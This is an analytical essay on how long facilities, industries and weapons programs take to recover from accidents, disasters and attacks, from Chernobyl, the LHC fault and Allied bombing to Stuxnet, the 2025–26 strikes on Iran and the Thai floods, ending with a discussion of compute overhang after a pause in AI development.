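An accident at one site can also slow the whole field. In the 15 years before Chernobyl, about 20 new reactors came into service each year, and five years afterwards the average was four, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. Even the fastest American reactors of the period took about five years to build, so most reactors that could have opened in 1991 would have to have been started before Chernobyl. Much of the drop therefore reflects earlier decisions, along with projects that stalled or ended after the accident.

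Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, estimated how Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a 1969 accident at Lucens, a small Swiss experimental reactor, affected reactor construction. The study used yearly data from 31 countries between 1965 and 2009 and controlled for energy use, interest rates, inflation and economic output. It measured the reactor capacity under construction in each country, which responds to an accident sooner than the number of reactors in service. Only Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, and its effect wore off in some groups of countries after ten to thirty years.

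Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared the yearly change in the number of working reactors before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries. Over the whole period, countries gained an average of about 0.2 reactors a year. After Chernobyl, yearly growth was lower by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country, depending on which other factors the calculation included. It was lower by 0.7 to 1.2 in the 15 democracies and by at most 0.3 in the other 19 countries.

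The same paper links nuclear power's decline in democracies partly to lobbying. In the US Congress, donations from fossil-fuel companies were associated with more votes against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before. The cross-country estimate is weaker than it looks because Chernobyl happened on the same date for every country, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Other changes in the mid-1980s, such as slower growth in electricity demand, may therefore be counted as part of Chernobyl's effect.

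The dispute over timing is sharpest in the United States. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that Three Mile Island halted the growth of the American fleet. But in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) found that about 40 percent of all reactor cancellations happened before 1979. Utilities also eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

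Koomey and Hultman blame several causes unrelated to accidents. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 percent a year to about 3 percent after the oil shocks. Utilities aim to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 percent more. Interest rates peaked near 20 percent, which greatly raises the cost of a plant that earns nothing during its years of construction. Both men accept that the accident raised costs and delayed reactors then under construction, but they point out that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

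Their count is strong evidence that the decline began before the accident, but it doesn't show how much the accident added. The 60 percent of cancellations that came later include plants that would have been cancelled anyway for lack of demand and plants that tighter rules made too expensive. New construction worldwide had also been falling since 1975, according to the German research institute DIW Berlin, or since 1977, according to Csereklyei.

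Whether an industry has returned to trend therefore depends on which years set the trend. The American industry never recovered from Three Mile Island if the trend is based on orders in the early 1970s, but if it is based on orders in 1978, there was little growth left for the accident to stop. Italy is a clearer case, since a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, led the country to close its reactors and ban new ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

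A long pause in reactor construction can continue after its cause is gone. Scientific American attributes today's high construction costs partly to stricter safety standards and partly to a shortage of experienced reactor builders, since less experienced workers make more mistakes and take longer to correct them. A reactor that has been shut for a decade still exists, but most of the people who knew how to build one have retired or moved to other work.

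### Machines with no substitute

Research machines face little of this public opposition, but there is often only one of each, so the whole field may have to wait if one breaks.

The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets at CERN, near Geneva, first circulated proton beams on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical joint between two magnets failed, causing an electric arc that punctured a helium vessel. The escaping gas tore magnets from their supports. Staff removed 53 magnets, repaired 16 and replaced the other 37 with spares. The last magnet was back underground by the end of April 2009. Protons circulated again on 20 November 2009, 14 months after the fault.

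Engineers could not be sure that the ring's thousands of other joints were sound, and repairing them all would have taken more than a year, so CERN ran the machine at half its design energy. A proton's energy in the ring is proportional to the current in the magnets, and the heat in a bad joint rises with the square of the current, so half the energy meant a quarter of the heat. Collisions at 7 trillion electronvolts began in March 2010. In 2012, at 8 trillion, physicists discovered the Higgs boson, the main thing the collider was built to find. CERN then shut the collider for two years to reinforce the joints and reached 13 trillion in June 2015, almost seven years after the fault. The collider has still not run at its design energy of 14 trillion.

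Full recovery has no clear meaning for the collider because it had never collided protons before the accident. It still hasn't reached its design energy 18 years later, although it made the discovery most physicists were waiting for less than four years after the accident.

Super-Kamiokande, a neutrino detector in a Japanese mine, also returned at reduced strength. Its tank holds 50,000 tonnes of water and is lined with glass light sensors, each half a metre across. On 12 November 2001, as staff refilled the tank after maintenance, one sensor imploded. The shock wave broke neighbouring sensors, and within seconds about 60 percent of the 11,146 main sensors were destroyed.

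Making so many new sensors takes years, so the team spread about 5,200 surviving and spare sensors evenly around the tank. They put a protective case on each one to prevent another chain reaction, and the detector was taking data again by the end of 2002. With fewer than half its sensors, it could no longer detect the faintest signals from the Sun, but it could still study higher-energy neutrinos, including a beam fired from a laboratory 250 kilometres away. It had its full number of sensors again in July 2006, 56 months after the accident.

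The Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico could not keep running in a reduced mode after it was damaged. Cables held a 900-tonne platform of instruments above its 305-metre-wide dish. On 10 August 2020 one cable slipped out of its socket. Replacements were on order when a second, larger cable broke on 6 November. Engineers decided that nobody could work safely on the structure, and the National Science Foundation, which owned the telescope, announced plans to take it down. The platform fell through the dish on 1 December.

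Funding probably affected recovery as much as the damage did. The Large Hadron Collider was new, and European governments had spent billions on it. Super-Kamiokande was five years old and central to Japanese physics. Arecibo had opened in 1963, and the National Science Foundation had been cutting its share of the running costs for years. Supporters proposed a new instrument costing several hundred million dollars, but in October 2022 the foundation chose to put an education centre on the site. Astronomers have moved some of Arecibo's work to a larger dish in China, but it cannot do Arecibo's radar work, which included tracking asteroids that pass close to the Earth. No radar of equal sensitivity has replaced Arecibo's.

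## Weapons and industrial programs after deliberate attack

Unlike the accidental cable failures at Arecibo, an attack can be repeated when repairs are nearly finished. The owner of a bombed site may therefore hide or scatter production or, as in the Gulf, have little reason to rebuild there. Damage estimates are also less trustworthy, because most come from governments with a stake in the findings.

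Attackers usually want the damage to look large, and targets do not always dispute exaggerated claims. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) quotes secret minutes in which Hitler told officials not to contradict a New York Times report that bombing had halved production in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Steel output there fell by about 10 percent during the raids of 1943.

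### German industry under Allied bombing

The Survey, an American body of civilians and officers, followed the armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants and cities, and questioned the surviving leaders. It also had the factories' records, which analysts of later attacks have rarely seen.

Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings. American bombers hit the town on 17 August and 14 October 1943. In September, its output was 35 percent of its level before the first raid, which implies that national output had fallen by about a third. Even losing all of Schweinfurt would have removed only about half of national output, less than the 75 percent loss that a Swedish expert claimed in a Press Association report printed that October.

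Despite further raids, bearing production was back to its old level by autumn 1944, about a year after the first attack. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production in the meantime. Users of bearings drew on large stocks and redesigned equipment to take other types. A new official with unlimited priority for workers and materials spread the industry over more sites. Machine tools also survived much better than the buildings around them. The attackers had to recover too, having lost 62 of 228 bombers in the October raid, and did not return for four months.

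German aircraft production also recovered after bombing. The German air force accepted 725 Messerschmitt 109 fighters in July 1943 but only 357 in December, although bad weather and the disruption from dispersing the factories caused part of the drop. In late February 1944 the Allies began hitting every known aircraft plant in Germany, yet the air force accepted more planes in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 planes in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the raids on the plants.

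Unused capacity explains much of this growth. Many German factories had run only one shift a day, and aircraft-body plants had far more capacity than they used. The raids pushed the government to use it, and a special staff took over control of fighter production from the air force. Output might have grown even faster without the bombing, so the figures show that production fully recovered, but not that it returned to trend. They may also overstate the recovery. The Survey could not establish what happened to most of the new fighters, and thought that managers might have sacrificed quality and spare parts to raise the count.

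Bombing had less effect on the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The British raided its development site at Peenemünde in August 1943 and killed Walter Thiel, who led work on the engine. Walter Dornberger, the general in charge of the program, later estimated the delay at four to six weeks, while other estimates are two months or more. Germany moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, where thousands of concentration-camp prisoners died, and began firing V-2s at Paris and London in September 1944. The Survey judged the Peenemünde attacks ineffective.

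Oil plants fared much worse because the Allies kept bombing them. Leuna, the largest plant making fuel from coal, restarted within about ten days of each of the first four attacks in 1944, but the next seven attacks kept it shut until mid-October.

| Plant shut by attack | Partial restart | Share of capacity reached before the next shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | About 10 days later | Not recorded |
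| 28 May | 6 days later | 75% |
| 7 July | 2 days later | 53% |
| 20 July | 3 days later | 35% |
| 28 July, then six more attacks to 7 October | 14 October | 28% |

Leuna averaged only 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war, losing roughly ten months of output in about eleven months. Its first four restarts were nonetheless faster than the Naka chip factory's recovery from its fire. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing and dispersing its oil plants, but synthetic fuel output still fell from 310,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September.

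A synthetic-rubber plant at Hüls gives a clearer measure of recovery from a single raid. The raid closed the plant for a month in June 1943, and it regained 72 percent of its capacity after three months and all of it after seven. The Survey concluded that no single attack had permanently disabled an essential industry, but individual factories were more vulnerable. A raid in August 1944 knocked out Opel's truck plant at Brandenburg, which never recovered, though the war ended only nine months later.

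Adapting also had a drawback. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* counts the dispersal of plants among the most important effects of the bombing. Scattered factories depended on trains to bring their parts together, and in late 1944 the Allies wrecked the railways.

People who worked on the Survey disagreed about its lesson. The *Summary Report* calls Allied air power decisive and says the attack on transport disorganised the whole German economy. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, later wrote in Outlook India that the bombing of industry, transport and cities had been "gravely disappointing", and the attacks on ball bearings and aircraft plants "sadly useless". The two accounts largely agree about bearings and aircraft but not about transport, where railway records support the *Summary Report*. Weekly freight-car loadings fell from about 900,000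 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French engineers were building near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and afterwards claimed to have set back Iraq's nuclear ambitions (Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so the raid succeeded completely if judged by the site alone.

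In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid triggered a new, secret weapons program. According to an earlier Braut-Hegghammer article, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011), Iraq gave the program its own staff, ample money and a clear mandate from Saddam Hussein three months after the raid. The previous program had been small and, in the article's words, "directionless and disorganized". By one widely repeated estimate, the staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000 over the next decade.

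Braut-Hegghammer also found that losing the reactor did delay Iraq, because it then had to enrich uranium, a slower and harder route to a bomb. The Duelfer Report, the American inspectors' account of Iraq's weapons programs, says that the loss of Osirak compelled Iraq to pursue secret enrichment by the mid-1980s (passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, saw no delay, arguing in a 2006 article quoted by New Statesman that the reactor could not have produced a bomb on its own and that the raid may have sped Iraq up. Fields notes that France had also promised to shut the reactor down if it detected any military use. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, made the best case for the other side. He argued that the raid only slowed Iraq, but that this was enough because Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in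 1990, and inspectors and sanctions stopped it from building one after the Gulf War.

Whether the 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor delayed Iraq's weapons program is disputed, because nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. If he would have sought a bomb anyway, the raid delayed him, but if he would have continued without committing to one, it gave him a reason to start. Either way, Iraq was close to a weapon about nine years later, and the 1991 war stopped the program more effectively than the raid had.

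### The sabotage of Natanz

Natanz, in central Iran, housed the country's main uranium-enrichment plant. Its centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. In 2009 and 2010 a computer worm, later named Stuxnet, damaged some of them. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found that Iran was feeding uranium into about 4,900 centrifuges in mid-2009 and fewer than 3,800 in early 2010. The number passed its mid-2009 level again in the first half of 2011. By that measure, full recovery took almost two years. That is close to the delay American officials privately claimed, which the New York Times reported in 2012 as 18 months to two years.

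Despite the Stuxnet attack, Iran produced more low-enriched uranium per month in 2010 than in 2009, because the remaining centrifuges ran better. It also had thousands of installed centrifuges not yet in use. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 2010 that the worm had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence for even this much damage was circumstantial, since Iran's early centrifuges often broke down by themselves. She thought the attack might have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix.

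Without the Stuxnet worm, Iran might have run many more centrifuges by 2011. The worm may therefore have put the program two years behind its expected growth, even if it did not set output back by two years. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing how fast Iran had planned to expand.

Iran's responses to two later acts of sabotage mattered more than the damage. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly workshop in July 2020, Iran began building a replacement inside a nearby mountain. According to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026), a new report raised alarm in September 2026 about that site, known as Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. When another attack cut power at Natanz in April 2021, intelligence officials told the New York Times that restoring production could take nine months. Within a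 week, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Trump said the strikes had "totally obliterated" the three sites. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a preliminary report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) suggested the damage was limited, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed it as low-confidence. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects several of the other estimates below.

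| Who | When | Estimate | What the estimate was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA | June 2025 | Months | The program in general |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | "Many years" | Ability to build nuclear weapons |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US intelligence chief | June 2025 | Years | Rebuilding the three sites |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 29 June 2025 | Months | Resuming enrichment |
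| Pentagon | 2 July 2025 | One to two years | The program in general |
| US intelligence agencies | Reported May 2026 | 9 to 12 months, up from 3 to 6 | Building a bomb, if Iran chose to |

Grossi was describing a restart and Gabbard something close to full recovery, so both estimates could be right. The Naka chip factory, for example, restarted more than two months before it reached full capacity. The Israeli commission and the US intelligence agencies, however, were both describing the ability to build a weapon, so their estimates of "many years" and a year or less conflict.

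The figures in the last row, which Middle East Eye (2026) took from Reuters, imply that the strikes added between three and nine months. That is closer to the DIA's early report than to any public statement by the leaders who ordered the attack. These agencies worked for the attacking side too, so a stake in the result does not explain every difference. They also made their estimates without access to the sites.

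Inspectors have done little to narrow the range. By November 2026, Iran had not let them into any bombed site, and they had inspected only the Bushehr power plant since June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran said it would not discuss inspections while under threat of attack. The IAEA could not confirm the location of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it should normally check every month. Grossi estimated that this was enough for up to ten bombs. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, thinks most of it is buried in tunnels at Isfahan.

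Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day and they have still not seen the plant. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellites have also shown regular but unexplained work at the bombed sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026).

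Iran is an unusual open case because outsiders might not know if it had restarted enrichment in a hidden hall. New Glenn is still grounded, but its return to flight would be public. For Iran, even the minimum recovery time is therefore unknown.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. They killed Iran's supreme leader and hit command centres, air defences, missile launch sites and airfields, but caused little further damage to the nuclear program. After two months of war, American agencies had not changed their estimate, and the IAEA's first report since the war began did not substantially change its assessment, according to Reuters (2026). By June some Western officials thought Iran was more likely to seek a bomb in secret than it had been before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*.

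Iran's missile industry appears to have recovered quickly. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran was repairing its missile sites faster than expected (summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated*). By October Iran had rebuilt missile and drone factories, according to Western officials cited in Ben Ari (2026), *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*. The White House disputes this, and Russia was reportedly supplying missiles as well, so a full arsenal does not prove that the factories are back at their old output.

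### What "set back by N years" can mean

Analysts who say that an attack set a weapons program back by a year may mean the time needed to rebuild its factories or the time needed to rush to a first weapon. A rush does not require all the factories, and a state that already has enough highly enriched uranium can do without most of its enrichment plant. The Arms Control Association estimates that before June 2025 Iran could have made enough weapons-grade material for several bombs within a week but would have needed perhaps six months to build warheads. Because building the warhead was the slowest step, Iran could have lost much of its enrichment capacity without delaying its first bomb by much.

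Neither meaning predicts when a weapon will exist, because that also depends on when the state decides to build one. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* points out that the American estimate of a year applies only if Tehran decides to pursue a weapon. Analysts gave that estimate in the summer of 2025 and still gave it the next May, because they count the year from that decision.

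Suppose a state needs six months to build a bomb, and an attack destroys equipment that takes a year to replace. The state then needs 18 months if it starts at once. How much the attack delays the bomb depends on whether and when the state had planned to build it.

| The state's plans | Bomb without attack | Bomb after attack | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already rushing | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months later |
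| Would decide in five years, still does | Month 66 | Month 66 | None |
| Would decide in five years, attack makes it decide now | Month 66 | Month 18 | 48 months earlier |
| Attack persuades it never to try | Month 66 | Never | Prevented |

In the second row, the state repairs its equipment long before it needs it. Braut-Hegghammer's account of Osirak resembles the third row, with a slower technical route added. In all four rows, the attack "set back" the program "by a year" in the sense that rebuilding takes a year.

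### When people and designs survive

A program whose scientists and designs survive does not have to repeat its research. Its recovery time depends on how quickly it can obtain buildings, machines and materials, which German industry could often do within months. Iraq could not replace a French reactor, but its scientists could work on another route to a bomb. The Arms Control Association argues that strikes cannot remove what Iran learned from its weapons work before 2003. Israel also tried to reduce that knowledge by killing more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025. No public evidence shows how much this slowed Iran, and a program with thousands of trained staff and written designs may replace individuals faster than it replaces centrifuges.

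Syria, by contrast, never rebuilt the building that Israel destroyed in September 2007, which the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. North Korea had reportedly helped to build it, so Syria may have had few people of its own who could build another. The civil war that began in 2011 then ended any remaining chance of rebuilding.

Judging from these cases, a single attack usually delays a knowledge-heavy program by months or a few years, and repeated attacks can hold output down for as long as they continue. Ending a program required further measures, such as the occupation of Germany or the inspections in Iraq after 1991. The same limit applies to proposals to deter rival AI projects by threatening their data centres, since researchers, code and copies of trained models could survive the loss of the machines.

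The evidence is thin and probably overrepresents attacks that failed to stop a program. A state that responds to an attack with a larger secret program eventually produces documents, defectors and inspection reports, while one that quietly drops its plans leaves little for historians to study.

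## Statistical studies of whether lost ground is regained

Germany's aircraft figures show a full recovery from the raids, but not whether output returned to trend. Economists usually judge this by comparing damaged firms or cities with similar undamaged ones.

Suppose a firm's sales growth slows from 10 percent in the year before a hurricane to 4 percent in the year after, while growth at similar firms elsewhere slows from 10 percent to 8. The hurricane accounts for 4 of the 6 points, because firms that had no hurricane also lost 2. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if growth in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the hurricane, which researchers check partly by testing whether the groups' growth moved alike beforehand.

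### Firms whose suppliers were in a disaster area

American listed companies must name any customer that provides more than a tenth of their sales. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) used these disclosures to link suppliers with 2,051 customer firms between 1978 and 2013. They matched the links with 41 hurricanes, blizzards, floods and other disasters, each of which did more than $1 billion of damage in under 30 days. To avoid counting disasters that struck both partners, they dropped every pair with headquarters less than 300 miles apart.

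Year-over-year quarterly sales growth at suppliers in the counties hit by disaster was 3 to 5 percentage points lower for about a year. The effect on their customers came later and was greatest three to four quarters after the disaster, when customers' growth was about 3 points lower. With the strictest controls, it was 2 points lower. This effect is large given that these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5 percent of their customers' costs on average.

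The damage depended on how easily a customer could buy the part elsewhere. The customer's growth fell by 5 percentage points when the supplier made a specialised product, but barely changed when it made a standard one. The customer's other suppliers, which no disaster had hit, also lost about 4 points of growth, presumably because a manufacturer that is short of one part orders less of the rest. In total, customers lost $2.40 in sales for each dollar of sales that suppliers lost.

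Customers' sales growth was back to normal after about seven quarters, but their sales were still below trend. A firm returning to its old path would show unusually fast growth in the second year, when its sales are compared with those of a depressed quarter. Barrot and Sauvagnat found no such overshoot and concluded that the sales were lost, not postponed. Chaining their quarterly estimates together implies that customers' sales were still 3 to 4 percent below expected levels throughout the second year, though this figure is rough because errors accumulate along the chain. It suggests that ordinary growth soon carried these firms past their old sales but not back to their trend.

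The main weakness of Barrot and Sauvagnat's study is that its main estimates use the location of each supplier's headquarters, not its factories. Some suppliers counted as damaged were therefore running normally, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. The main sample also contains only listed firms, though a second set of supplier links gave similar results. Barrot and Sauvagnat caution against applying the estimates to much larger shocks, for which firms may prepare more carefully. Effects were weaker in areas where disasters were common.

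### Japan after the 2011 earthquake

The Tohoku earthquake was a much larger shock, and researchers have much fuller data on the firms around it. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit-reporting agency's records on about 750,000 Japanese firms, including lists of their suppliers and customers. They compared firms one to four supplier-customer links from the nearest firm in the disaster area with firms at least five links away. They excluded the four worst-hit prefectures to keep direct damage from distorting the comparison.

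| Position in the supply chain | Sales growth in the year after the earthquake, compared with distant firms |
|---|---|
| Customers of firms in the disaster area | 3.8 points lower |
| Customers of those customers | 2.8 points lower |
| Suppliers of firms in the disaster area | 3.1 points lower |
| Suppliers of those suppliers | 2.1 points lower |

Firms inside the disaster area grew 3.3 percentage points more slowly than firms elsewhere, and their direct customers did about as badly. Using an economic model, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster cut Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year, and that the cut would have been 0.21 points without the links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

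Power shortages are the main rival explanation. Several power stations shut down, and the government ordered large users in eastern Japan to cut consumption by 15 percent that summer. Firms near the disaster area were more likely both to lose power and to trade with damaged firms. But western Japan runs on a different electrical frequency and can exchange little power with the east, so its supply hardly changed, and Carvalho and colleagues found a similar pattern among firms there. When they looked only at firms with a single plant, the effect on direct customers shrank from 3.8 to 2.3 points, which suggests that some larger companies had damaged plants of their own.

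The result on customers also took time to emerge. In an early draft of *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and Saito found no statistically significant effect on firms with suppliers in the affected area, only on firms with customers there. They also found that firms with partners in the area tended to form new business links. A firm that finds a new supplier can recover without waiting for the old one.

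Both versions miss some of the best-known damage. Renesas's Naka chip factory is in Ibaraki, outside the four prefectures, and the company had its headquarters in Tokyo, so a carmaker that ran short of Naka's chips does not count as the customer of a damaged firm for that reason. The sales data also stop about a year after the earthquake, so they show that the losses spread but cannot be used to date a return to trend. Industrial production in the four prefectures was still 3.5 percent below its pre-earthquake level in February 2012.

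### Bombed cities

Longer records exist for the Japanese cities that American aircraft bombed in the Second World War. The raids destroyed 2.2 million buildings, almost half of all the structures in 66 cities. Yet about 80 percent of the 303 cities for which Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, had data were virtually untouched, which gave them a large comparison group. They asked how much of a city's wartime loss of population share was still there years later. In simplified form, their equation is

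$$s_{1960} - s_{1947} = (\rho - 1)\,\nu + \text{other influences}$$

Here s is the logarithm of a city's share of the national population, ν is the change in it that the war caused, and ρ is the part of that change that lasts. If the damage is permanent, ρ is 1 and the war has no effect on later growth. If the city regains everything it lost after the war, ρ is 0. To separate the effect of bombing from earlier growth, Davis and Weinstein estimated ν from the numbers of buildings destroyed and people killed per resident.

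"Bones, Bombs, and Break Points" (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) measured how much of their lost population share Japanese cities regained after the bombing of the Second World War. Its measure, ρ − 1, is 0 if cities regained none of the lost share and −1 if they regained all of it. The first estimate was −1.05 by 1960, which means full recovery. However, fast-growing cities may have been bombed more heavily, and they would have grown quickly after the war anyway. After allowing for prewar growth, the estimate was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical city had regained about three-quarters of its lost share after 15 years and all of it after 20. Reconstruction grants made little difference, partly because most of the money went to rural areas.

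One objection is that many of the returning residents were refugees going home, so their return is weak evidence of a strong local economy. Davis and Weinstein answer with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the bombs killed about 21 percent and 8.5 percent of the population, respectively. Those people could not return, but both cities got back to their prewar growth trends, Hiroshima more slowly. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2008), they studied eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and found that bombed cities typically regained even the industries they had before the bombing.

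A city's share of the population is a relative measure, so it would be the same if every city in Japan had fallen 20 years behind. Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery to advantages that bombs do not remove, such as harbours, rivers and flat land. Where the advantage was having other businesses nearby, a temporary loss could have lasting effects. Occupation forces requisitioned much of Yokohama's business district after the war, offices settled elsewhere, and the old centre never regained its lead.

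### Hard disks after the Thai floods

The price of storing a gigabyte on a hard disk measures the progress of a technology, which company sales and city populations do not. That price had been falling for decades when floodwater reached the industrial estates north of Bangkok in October 2011. Thailand then made about 40 percent of the world's hard disks. The flood shut factories belonging to Western Digital, one of the two largest makers, and to Nidec, which supplied most of the small motors that spin the disks.

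World shipments of hard drives fell from about 175 million in the third quarter of 2011 to about 120 million in the fourth, and Western Digital's halved. The company restarted a production line about seven weeks after it had stopped. Seagate's factories stayed dry, but it had too few parts and also shipped fewer drives. Its profit still roughly quadrupled because prices had jumped. Worldwide unit sales never returned to their old level, but the flood explains little of that, since sales of personal computers were falling and flash memory was replacing disks in laptops. The storage capacity shipped passed its old level in 2012.

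The price took longer to recover. Cheap drives cost roughly 4 cents a gigabyte just before the flood. Within weeks their price had at least doubled in some shops, and it took around two years to return to 4 cents. By late 2014 it was roughly 3 cents. How much higher that was than it would have been without the flood depends on how fast the price would otherwise have fallen.

| Assumed yearly fall in price without the flood | Expected price after three years | Actual price compared with it |
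|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0.9 cents | 3.5 times as high |
| 30 percent | 1.4 cents | 2.2 times as high |
| 20 percent | 2.0 cents | 1.5 times as high |
| 10 percent | 2.9 cents | About the same |

A fall of 40 percent a year is close to the record of the previous decade. But engineers were already running out of ways to pack data more tightly on a disk. Growth in density had slowed from around 40 percent a year to 20 percent or less by about the time of the flood, and the intended replacement technique, which heats the disk with a laser, did not sell in quantity until the 2020s. Mergers announced before the flood were also reducing the industry from five makers to three, which gave the remaining companies less reason to cut prices.

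The price of a gigabyte is the price of a drive divided by its capacity. A flood can raise the price of a drive for a year or two, but it has little effect on capacity, which depends on laboratories far from Thailand. A single shock should leave a gap between actual prices and the 40 percent path that stays the same or shrinks. Instead, the gap kept widening after the factories had recovered, which suggests that technical progress slowed. The flood probably caused most of the high prices of 2012 but only a small part of those in 2014. These shares can't be measured exactly because there was no unaffected hard-disk industry to compare against.

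### The search for overhang

Hard-disk laboratories kept working while the factories were flooded, but hard-disk prices did not fall back to their earlier trend afterwards. Some people worry that a pause in AI development would end differently, because unused capacity, known as overhang, would build up during the pause and allow unusually fast progress afterwards. If chips kept improving during a five-year ban on more capable AI, developers could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended, and society would have little time to adjust.

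Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looks for technologies that followed a clear trend, paused because of an outside cause, and then grew rapidly back to the trend because an input had improved in the meantime. It covers the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly record a technology's cost and output over time, and 21 case studies of technological records.

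Heninger found one partial match, the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work. The record was next broken in 1947, but rapid progress resumed only in 1963, with the first jet-powered record. Jet engines had been developing for aircraft all the while, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. After 1963 the record rose very quickly for two years, but it did not quite reach the line Heninger had drawn through the records of 1920 to 1940 before stalling again.

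Other candidates failed for different reasons. Optical fibre capacity paused and then caught up with its trend, but the cause was technical, since the next design needed three changes to work at once. America banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general improved, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make.

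Heninger offers three tentative explanations:

- Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Biologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974 and replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later. The rules are still tighter than they were before 1974.
- A ban drives away investors and staff. Investors may come back quickly, but researchers who have changed careers may not.
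- The input may stop improving. Racing cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is a major part of the market for advanced chips.

Critics reply that AI is different because it may be limited mainly by computing power. In most technologies, progress depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause and has to start again. If AI depends mainly on chips, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause, developers could catch up by buying more of them. Some critics also cite American aircraft carriers. Treaties limited warship building between the world wars while aircraft improved, and the carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. A country at war would have built many carriers anyway, so the example is weak evidence of overhang.

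The reply about chips has some merit, but it conflicts with Heninger's third explanation, which has become stronger since 2023 because AI now uses a much larger share of advanced chips. Which side is right depends on what a pause stops. If companies are still allowed to sell access to existing models, they will keep buying chips and chipmakers will keep improving them. If a pause also ended those sales, it would remove much of the money that pays for better chips.

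The search is also weaker evidence than its size implies, because few technologies ever pause for outside reasons. One partial match among 156 entries and case studies would be a very low rate if all of them had paused this way, but Heninger does not say how many did. If only five or ten did, one partial match would leave the question fairly open.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves the developer permanently two years behind. In the other, the developer returns to an underlying path once the pause ends, so the pause has no long-run effect. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where.

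In an invented example of a middle case, the computing power that goes into the largest models grows fourfold a year, with cheaper chips contributing a factor of 1.4 and bigger budgets the rest. After a two-year pause, the same budget buys about twice as much computing power. Without the pause, developers would have been using 16 times as much as before, so they are still short by a factor of eight. At fourfold growth, computing power doubles every half year, so cheaper chips would cut the delay from two years to about a year and a half. Developers could regain the rest only by raising their budgets faster than before.

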